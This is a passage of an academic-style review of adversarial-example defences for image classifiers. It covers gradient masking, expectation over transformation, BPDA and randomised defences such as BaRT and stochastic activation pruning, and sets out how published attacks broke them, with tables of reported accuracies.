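These cases come from a study by Athalye and colleagues of nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The study covered every accepted paper that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The study's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, under each paper's own threat model.

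| Defence, without added adversarial training | Data | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, averaged over pixels) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
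| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Digits | 0.005 (ℓ2, averaged over pixels) | 55% |
| *Not masked:* adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| *Not masked:* cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

Stochastic activation pruning and random resizing rely on randomness, which attackers counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The two defences whose original claims held up were both forms of adversarial training.

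The count is slightly harsh because it includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which is a way to detect adversarial examples. Its developers said they did not intend it as a defence, and attackers could beat it without repairing the gradient. It missed adversarial examples made on the undefended network if that network was very confident in its wrong answers.

### Newer defences that mask gradients

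Masking remains common enough that Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists it among the main faults in how researchers test defences. A recent example is compression, where the defender compresses and decompresses each image before classifying it, hoping to discard the perturbation. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested several compressors on ImageNet, including a neural one called Hyperprior. Accuracy with Hyperprior was 79.2% on clean images, and still 79.2% after 400 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. When they replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers, accuracy under attack was 78.7%, so the real gradient was apparently no more useful to the attack than noise.

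They then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used it for the backward pass. This form of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.02%. Even computing the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged reduced accuracy to 3.2%.

Räber and colleagues argue that some compressors provide robustness that is not masking. These are the ones that fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaf texture on a tree. They compared two settings of a compressor called CRDR:

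| PGD steps at ε = 8/255 | CRDR, less realistic | CRDR, more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Realism clearly helps in this comparison. Räber and colleagues' main evidence against masking is that the more realistic setting's own gradient gave a slightly stronger attack than the imitation network's (23.9% accuracy against 26.6%), so it is not as useless as Hyperprior's. But accuracy was still falling at 400 steps, and the comparison with the imitation network used only 10. With either setting, the loss also varied about six times as much around an image as it did for the classifier alone. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the remaining 6.5% accuracy would survive a better attack. When they added the realistic compressor to 11 of the top models on RobustBench, all became less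 accurate.

Masking can also come from the way a defence combines several predictions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a network that takes noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes predictions from several of its layers. CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers. The final score for each class is its third-highest result. Each final score therefore depends directly on only a few of the layers' scores, and which ones can change from one attack step to the next.

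The defence had looked convincing partly because large perturbations made against it resembled the target class, as they tend to with robust networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy and PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then built adversarial examples on a copy of the network that took a plain average instead of using CrossMax. Transferring them to the real network cut accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the noise cut it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more noise draws and a different loss cut it to 11.3%. These figures come from only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

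Attacks can have faults too. In the first version of that evaluation, a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget. The corrected version saves the finished images and checks them with a separate program.

### Masking learned in training

Training alone can cause a network to mask its gradient, without any added component. In single-step adversarial training, the fast gradient sign method generates training examples from the network's own gradient. Training can then reduce the loss either by making the network classify hard examples correctly or by changing its gradient so that the single step produces easy ones.

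Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found strong signs of the second outcome. Images perturbed using the trained digit network's gradient were also easy for other networks to classify. They fooled an undefended network of the same design 24.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for images perturbed using that network's own gradient. Many of the perturbations traced the outline of the digit. When shown only the perturbation, the trained network still identified the digit 43% of the time.

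The loss surface explains why the attack failed. Along the network's own gradient, the loss rose sharply over a very short distance and then changed little, so a full-sized step went past the rise. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with this by taking a small random step of size $\alpha$ before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

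Here $u$ is random normal noise. The total change stays within ε, and the attack still computes only one gradient. The table shows how often each attack fooled networks that had undergone single-step adversarial training.

| Single-step attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | ImageNet, ε = 16/256 |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own gradient | 3.6% | 26.8% |
| Gradient from a network of another design | 18.2% | 36.5% |
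| Random step first, then its own gradient | 34.1% | 64.3% |

The random step also helped against undefended networks, raising the error rate of one ImageNet network from 69.7% to 80.1%. The loss surface can therefore be rough close to the image even without adversarial training, though the random step had a smaller effect on undefended networks. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples from several other, fixed networks to the training data, so that the network being trained could not make these examples easier by changing its own gradient. This greatly improved robustness to transfer attacks but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images and under white-box attacks.

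Training with many PGD steps makes gradient masking much less likely. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) compared PGD with a gradient-free attack on adversarially trained networks. The two attacks found similarly damaging perturbations for almost every image.

Even multi-step training is not completely safe. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

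$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the network's probabilities change between the clean image and the perturbed one, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that change counts. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They found that two runs with identical settings but different random seeds could turn out very differently:

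| Accuracy | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who compared the two runs only on clean images and under PGD would choose the one with masked gradients, even though it is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack.

How often masking occurs depends on $\beta$ and the batch size. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With $\beta = 3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, masking occurred in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256 and none with 512. With $\beta = 1$ it occurred in every run, and with $\beta = 6$ in one run out of 30.

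Li and colleagues suspect that the KL term is the cause. The training attack is designed to raise this term, and the network is trained to lower it. The perturbed image's probabilities are never compared with the correct label, so the network may overfit to the training attack. In one masked run, accuracy on the attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on the clean ones. Some runs later recovered without help. To make a run recover, they recommend monitoring how well the attack converges during training and adding Gaussian noise to the training images when it stops converging.

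### Whether masking is worth anything

Masking stops some attacks. Earlier white-box attacks all failed when Carlini and Wagner ran them unchanged on distilled networks, and a standard PGD program would fail against Hyperprior. But few attackers have full access to the network and are unwilling to adapt their attack. For distilled networks, the adaptation can be one line of code that divides the logits by 100. Attackers without access to the weights are far more common, and they can't compute the gradient directly even when it isn't masked.

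Slowing an attack does not improve robust accuracy, which depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues therefore reject attack time as a measure of robustness, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The delay could still deter an attacker who needs thousands of images, but a defender who relies on it should report how long attacks take rather than a robust accuracy.

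Transfer attacks are the main limit on what masking can achieve, as with the classifier that reports only "airplane". *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the point to any defence that leaves the wrong predictions in place. In Tramèr and colleagues' results, transfer was sometimes less effective than a repaired white-box attack, but it still fooled their digit network five times as often as the network's own gradient did.

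Query attacks similarly limit the protection that gradient masking gives. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, lowered the accuracy of the masked TRADES run more than PGD did.

Defenders cannot always keep a classifier secret either. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the current US voluntary guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify ballot marks. An attacker could therefore study the classifier in advance and choose a loss that avoids the zero gradients.

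## Random changes to the input

Most of the masking defences above treat an image the same way every time. A defender can instead change each image at random before classifying it, so that an attacker never knows exactly what the network will receive. The defender draws a transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$ and returns $f(t(x))$ in place of $f(x)$.

### Resizing, cropping and noise

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized images 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded them by placing each at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide. The smallest size allows 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and all the sizes together allow 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining. They tested it on clean images that Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, classified correctly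 without the defence. With the defence, the network still classified 97.3% of them correctly.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence against three kinds of attacker. The first ignored the defence, the second attacked the network with one fixed pattern in place, and the third attacked 21 fixed patterns together. The table shows how often Inception-v3 still classified the attacked images correctly when the defence drew new patterns at random.

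| Attack | Ignoring the defence | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack take many steps but did worse than a single-step attack, probably because both look for the smallest change that fools the network. Their adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary, so shifting the image slightly can restore the correct classification, whereas the single-step attack changes the image by the full amount allowed. In a separate test, enlarging images by one pixel, from 330 to 331, raised accuracy on Carlini–Wagner examples from 2.6% to 97.8%.

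Added noise works against such examples for the same reason. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared random noise with fixed changes such as compression and colour rounding. Attacks that minimised the perturbation cut accuracy to 0%, and every kind of change they tested restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The size of the change mattered more than its type.

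An attacker can respond with a larger perturbation, even without knowing which of these defences is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed an attack against Laplace noise and used it on a CIFAR-10 network that added Gaussian noise. A single step of the attack cut accuracy from 92.5% to 23.8%, and further steps reduced it to 0%.

### Why one draw misleads

An attacker who knows the defence can compute a gradient through it. Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby original pixels, so backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to the original image. But this gives the gradient for only one random draw. If the defence places the image one pixel further to the left, many of the gradient's components change size and some change sign.

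Suppose the slope for one colour value averages 1 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 3. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging over 10 draws raises this to 85%, and over 30 draws to 97%.

An attack that reuses the same random draws at every step can find a perturbation that works only on those draws. When Xie and colleagues ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on 21 patterns, accuracy fell to 0.6% on those patterns but was still 62.9% on new random ones.

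### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with both problems. At each step of PGD, the attacker:

1. draws $m$ new transformations $t_1, \dots, t_m$ from the defence's distribution;
2. applies each one to the current image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, using BPDA for any transformation without a useful derivative;
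3. averages the $m$ gradients;
4. takes a step in the direction of the average and projects the result back into the budget.

As a formula, this is

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x} L\big(f(t_j(x^{i})),\, y\big)\Big)\Big)$$

The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The mean gradient over $m$ draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of the direction that raises the expected loss fastest.

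An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ draws per step computes $k \times m$ gradients. Against resizing and padding, Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Using every pattern at every step would have taken about 12.5 million gradients. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on all the patterns as "computationally impossible", but the attack worked with a random sample of them.

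EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at ε = 0.031, although the 32.8% was measured with a larger perturbation budget. The attack also made the network output the attacker's chosen class for every image. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

EOT also defeated Guo and colleagues' random cropping defence, which cuts 30 random squares, each 90 pixels wide, from an image and takes a vote over them. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of an image and found that, under EOT, random JPEG compression and blurring helped only marginally, while random colour changes did not help at all.

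When answers vary between draws, an attack's measured success rate depends on the rule for counting a success. Suppose a perturbed image gets the wrong label on 60% of draws. It will fool a single-draw classifier 60% of the time, and a classifier that takes a vote over many draws almost always. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, it would count as a success only 0.6% of the time. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends scoring the network's average output over enough draws to make the answer stable. Researchers often use a single draw, or the same 10 to 30 draws that the attack uses at each step.

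Averaging gradients over random draws does not reveal which draw the defence will use next. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied defences that clean images with a diffusion model and found a mean correlation of only 0.17 between the EOT gradient and the gradient for the draw that the defence actually used. The paper concludes that EOT is a transfer attack from the average model to one particular draw. The low correlation shows how much stronger an attacker who knew the draw could be. It does not by itself make EOT a poor attack, because a white-box attacker does not know the draw in advance.

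### The Barrage of Random Transforms

After EOT broke defences that used a single transformation, some defenders combined many. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT, which applies randomly chosen transformations in random order and with random strengths. One draw might swirl the image, reduce its colours to 40 levels and then blur it, while the next might blur it first and then erase half of its frequencies. They hoped that no single perturbation could remain effective across so many combinations.

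BaRT's developers tested it with EOT, using up to 40 draws per step according to NVIDIA. They reported 36% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training (Sitawarin, 2022, *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*). Some of the transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful derivative, so the developers trained small neural networks to imitate them and used those networks' gradients, a form of BPDA.

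Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, checked whether these gradients were good enough. They rebuilt BaRT, because its developers could not release the code, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every attack used EOT and 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, and the attacks differed only in the gradient they used for the transformations.

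| Gradient used for the transformations | BaRT, 26 transformations | BaRT, 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Pretend the image is unchanged | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Using the imitation networks worked worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels within about 10 pixels of it, while cropping and enlarging an image can move its contents much further. BaRT also applies several transformations in a row, so one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

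Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this kind. They used 33 transformations, substituted smooth versions for those without a derivative, and tuned the settings automatically to maximise robustness. On Imagenette, the defence kept 70.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT but 6.3% under a better attack, which also relied on random draws.

The better attack makes three changes. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, but the defence averages the network's outputs before choosing a class. The attack therefore averages the logits first, then increases the gap between the highest wrong class and the correct one. It also gives more weight to the gradient through the network's shortcut connections, which varies less between draws. Finally, it uses momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones and so averages the gradient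 over time.

All three changes strengthened the attack. Without momentum, the attack reduced accuracy to 51%, and with momentum alone it reduced accuracy to 23%. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacks whose gradients varied least between draws were the most effective. Plain EOT optimised the right objective, but its gradient estimates were too noisy for the number of steps it took.

AutoAttack with ten draws per step did even worse than plain EOT, leaving 85.5% accuracy. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as the network misclassifies the image. With a randomised defence, that single error may be luck, and the network may classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

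The table compares the tuned defence with adversarial training, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |
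| Adversarial training with PGD | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 46.9% | 87.4% | 33.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the transformations seem to give some robustness, but adversarial training gives more at about the same clean accuracy. Combining the two is worse than adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps per batch during training, while their attack's results level off only after more than 1,000. The network therefore trained on weak adversarial examples, as happened with thermometer encoding.

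### Attacks without averaging

Attackers needed a better method than plain EOT to break BaRT, but many simpler defences can be broken without EOT. Gao and colleagues repeated five published attacks using only one random draw per step.

| Defence | Published attack (steps × draws) | Success | One draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
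| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 steps | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 steps | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 steps | 96.1% |

Resizing and activation pruning fell without any other change to the attack, and resizing needed only a fifth as many steps. Cropping needed smaller steps, while the last two defences needed steps that were both smaller and more numerous. (K-winners-take-all is not random at all. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the gradient jumpy, and the published attack smoothed it by averaging over random points near the image.)

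PGD can succeed with one draw per step because it averages out some of the randomness over successive steps. In the earlier example, a single draw gave the right sign 63% of the time. Thirty such steps take as much computation as one step averaged over 30 draws. About 19 of them move the colour value in the right direction and 11 in the wrong direction, for a net movement of about eight steps in the right direction. If the steps are small, the errors largely cancel before they disrupt the attack.

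These results change the explanation for the original 32.8% on resizing and padding. Xie and colleagues' multi-step attacks failed largely because they reused the same patterns throughout. Drawing one new pattern per step would have been enough, without averaging over many at each step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which had broken the last two defences in the table, similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that does not depend on it in a principled way.

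EOT does help when the noise is large. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that add Gaussian noise and take a vote over 500 noisy copies of the image. The attacks tried to force one particular wrong class at ε = 8/255. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images. An attack using 1,000 single-draw steps, which computes the same number of gradients, succeeded on 34.8%. At σ = 0.25, single-draw PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. Gao and colleagues suggest that averaging over draws makes the gradient reliable enough for larger steps.

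### Robustness and invariance

Adding more noise may make attacks harder, but the defender then has to train the network on noisy images. This training makes the network more invariant to the noise, meaning that its answers depend less on it. If every draw of the noise gave the same answer as the unchanged image, an attacker could ignore the noise. Gao and colleagues argue that these defences therefore lose robustness as they recover accuracy.

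They illustrate this with the one-dimensional population from earlier, with classes from $N(1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$ and noise from $N(1,1)$, but with an attack budget of 0.5 instead of 1. With the boundary still at 0, a noisy positive input follows $N(2,2)$ and is classified correctly with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%. A noisy negative input follows $N(0,2)$ and is classified correctly half the time. The average clean accuracy is 71.1%.

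The attacker moves every input by 0.5 towards the wrong side. This lowers the two probabilities to $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})$ = 85.6% and $\Phi(-0.5/\sqrt{2})$ = 36.2%, which average 60.9%. Gao and colleagues' measure, which they call robust accuracy, is therefore 60.9/71.1, or 85.7%.

Training moves the boundary to 1, where both classes have clean accuracy $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$ = 76.0% and accuracy under attack $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$ = 63.8%. A majority vote then removes the effect of the noise.

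| Stage | Right on clean inputs | Right under attack, of all inputs | Right under attack, of those right when clean | The same, with new noise for the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| Noise, boundary moved to suit it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% | 72.2% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

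By Gao and colleagues' measure, robustness falls from 85.7% to 82.2% as the defender recovers accuracy. Accuracy under attack, measured over all inputs, rises from 60.9% to 69.1% over the same stages. A user who wants the most right answers under attack would prefer the vote, or no defence at all.

Their measure also assumes the noise is identical before and after the attack. A deployed defence draws new noise each time, so it may classify an input correctly on the first run and incorrectly on the second, even without an attack. In the last column, which accounts for this, the noisy classifiers look less robust than the undefended one.

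The attack budget also affects the results. At a budget of 1.5, accuracy under attack over all inputs falls from 39.1% with noise alone to 36.2% after training and 30.9% after the vote. The noise does help at this budget, but all three accuracies are below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### What the theorem covers

Gao and colleagues proved that the trade-off holds throughout this process. They measured invariance as the probability that the noisy classifier agrees with the undefended one. As the boundary $k$ moves from 0 to 1, and again when the defender adds a vote, invariance strictly rises and robust accuracy strictly falls.

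The proof fixes the budget at 1, where accuracy under attack over all inputs is one half, as in the earlier table, wherever the boundary lies. Robust accuracy is therefore

$$\mathrm{Rob}(k) = \frac{1/2}{\mathrm{Acc}(k)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(k)$ is clean accuracy. It falls only because clean accuracy rises, so the theorem does not show that training on noise makes a classifier wrong more often under attack.

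The same problem affects some experiments on real networks. Gao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks before and after training them on noisy images, again trying to make the networks predict one particular class.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
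| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Attack success rises after training at every noise level. But at σ = 0.25 or more, the untrained networks do little better than guessing, which would get 10% of these images right, so they are too inaccurate to be useful however rarely the attack forces its chosen class.

Their experiment with BaRT is stronger evidence against the defence. They used up to six transformations on Imagenette and trained the network on transformed images until its clean accuracy exceeded 90%. Attacks then succeeded nearly every time.

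Dziedzic and Krishnan reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that random perturbations give almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network is trained on them. Their measure helps explain the difference. They report accuracy over all test images, so a network that misclassifies clean images scores poorly even if it resists attacks. Their best defences also add noise inside the network, which the theorem does not cover.

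The theorem also does not rule out a benefit from training on noise. Adding noise does not help a network that ignores it, but that network may differ from the one the defender started with. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise can move the decision boundary further from the images. This cannot happen in the one-dimensional model, because the undefended boundary is already the best one.

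Gao and colleagues make an exception for randomised smoothing, where the vote over noisy copies of the input can be used to prove that no perturbation within a certain distance changes the answer. They also accept that random transformations can hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries. They expected their argument to apply to purification with diffusion models, but lacked the resources to test it.

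They see more promise in randomness that divides a task into separate parts, such as frequency bands of a speech recording. If the model can classify from any one part, and a perturbation that works on one part does not work on the others, the attacker has to split the perturbation budget across all of them. Random resizing does not have this effect, because every resized copy contains the whole image and a single perturbation can fool nearly all of them.

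## Random noise in weights and activations

Random resizing and added noise change only the input image. A defender can also add noise to the network's weights or activations (the values each layer passes to the next). The output is then $f(x; w, \epsilon)$, where $x$ is the image, $w$ is the fixed weights and $\epsilon$ is a random draw, so each run processes the same image with a slightly different network.

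Where the noise is added affects the gradient available to an attacker, even in a linear model with score $w \cdot x$. Adding noise $z$ to the input gives $w \cdot (x + z)$, whose gradient with respect to $x$ is still $w$, while adding noise $\eta$ to the weights gives $(w + \eta) \cdot x$, whose gradient is $w + \eta$. If a weight is 0.1 and the Gaussian noise on it has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single draw gives the attacker the wrong sign 16% of the time. In a deep network, the defender can add noise at every layer and either set its strength layer by layer or learn it during training.

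### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched off a random part of each layer at each run. For a layer with activations $h_j$, the defence makes $r$ random draws, and each draw picks activation $j$ with probability $p_j$. An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability $q_j$:

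$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

The defence sets the dropped activations to zero and divides each surviving one by $q_j$, its probability of surviving, so the expected value of every activation is unchanged. In a layer of 100 activations with 100 draws, an activation of average size survives 63% of the time. One three times as large survives 95% of the time, and one a tenth as large survives 10% of the time.

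The method needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. A four-step attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, averaging ten gradients per step, reduced accuracy to 76.7%, while a similar attack on the undefended network reduced accuracy to 31.0%. However, adversarial examples made on the undefended network cut the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defence did much better than one who attacked it directly, which is a common sign of masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise and heavy computation involved in attacking the pruned network.

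Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten gradients per step and repaired a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. In 2020, Dhillon, the defence's first author, and Carlini, one of its attackers, published a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. They explain that the defence is supposed to average its output over many runs, but Carlini's re-implementation had left this out. A single run is less accurate, so he had needed twice the prescribed number of draws to reach the published clean accuracy of about 83%. With twice the draws, an average activation survives 87% of the time instead of 63%, so the attack had faced a weaker defence.

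They restored the correct number of draws, averaged over 100 runs and tried again on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. In the table, targeted success means that the network predicted the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

| Version of the defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 re-implementation | Average of ten gradients per step | 0% accuracy |
| Correct | The same attack, over 10,000 steps | Under 50% targeted success |
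| Correct | Examples made on the undefended network | 70% targeted success |
| Correct | Pruning in the forward pass only | 0.1% accuracy |

The last attack is a form of BPDA. It runs the pruned network forwards but computes the gradient as if nothing had been pruned. The defended network still drops activations at random whenever it classifies an image, yet the attack brings its accuracy down to 0.1%. The random dropping therefore gave almost no protection of its own, and nearly all the measured robustness came from the broken gradient. This is plausible because each activation keeps its average value and the defender averages many runs, so the final answer should be close to the original network's.

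The case also shows that EOT alone can overestimate robustness. An evaluator who only averaged ten gradients per step on the correct version would have accepted a defence with almost no robustness. Dhillon and Carlini note that BPDA also has limits, since it often makes attacks less effective. Gao and colleagues' single-draw attack on pruning, described earlier, repeated the published 2018 attack, so it may also have been run against the weaker version of the defence.

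Dhillon and colleagues had also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights and to the activations of the same network. Neither helped, and they could not explain why pruning worked when other kinds of randomness did not. The erratum suggests that pruning appeared to work because it damaged the gradient more than the noise did.

### Noise layers

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) puts a noise layer before every convolution. Unlike pruning, which is applied to a finished network, this method adds noise during training as well as during classification. On CIFAR-10, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image, whose values run from 0 to 1, and 0.1 before each later convolution. To classify an image, the defender runs the network several times and adds up the probabilities, and about ten runs were enough.

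They tested the defence with a Carlini–Wagner attack adjusted for the noise. A constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small. At $c = 0.03$, the defence kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for the best rival tested and 8.9% for the undefended network. At $c = 0.2$, the defence's accuracy fell to 34.8%.

The choice of attack probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, since random changes easily undo Carlini–Wagner examples, as random resizing did. The defence does less well under PGD. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) lists random self-ensemble at 40% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary adversarial training at 46.1%, though on different networks. Liu and colleagues also found adversarial training with PGD slightly more robust than their method, but argued that it took about ten times as long to train.

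Compared with a single run, averaging 50 runs raised accuracy by about 8 points under weaker attacks but lowered it under the strongest ones. The vote had a similar effect on the classifier on the number line.

### Noise whose strength the network learns

Liu and colleagues set the noise levels by hand. Rakin and colleagues made them trainable. Their method, parametric noise injection, replaces each weight $v_i$ in a layer with

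$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a single number for the layer. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Training treats $\alpha$ like any other parameter, with gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{v}_i}\,\eta_i$$

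The noise can go into activations instead. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) also considers a separate $\alpha$ for each channel or element.

Ordinary training pushed the noise coefficient $\alpha$ below 0.01 in every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, and PGD then reduced accuracy to 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with adversarial training and kept it on while generating the adversarial examples. The first layer settled at $\alpha = 0.146$ and one other early layer at 0.771, while most of the later layers stayed close to zero. When they turned the noise off while generating the examples, training went badly, with one layer's $\alpha$ reaching 5.856 and accuracy under PGD at 18.1%.

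With the noise on throughout, the network kept 45.9% accuracy under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. A network with adversarial training alone kept 39.1% and had slightly lower clean accuracy. The attack sampled noise at each step but did not average over it.

Rakin and colleagues denied that a noisy gradient explained the gain. The defence passed the usual checklist for masking, though the 2022 paper's title is a warning against trusting such a pass, and accuracy stopped falling after about 40 attack steps. They argued that if single noisy gradients were the obstacle, more steps should eventually have overcome it. But more steps of the same size do not necessarily average out the noise, since each one can undo part of the last. The single-draw attacks that Gao and colleagues got to work often needed smaller steps as well as more of them. Better evidence for the defence is that adversarial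 examples made on a noisy network transferred to an ordinary adversarially trained one about as well as examples made in the other direction, so the noisy gradient was still of some use to an attacker.

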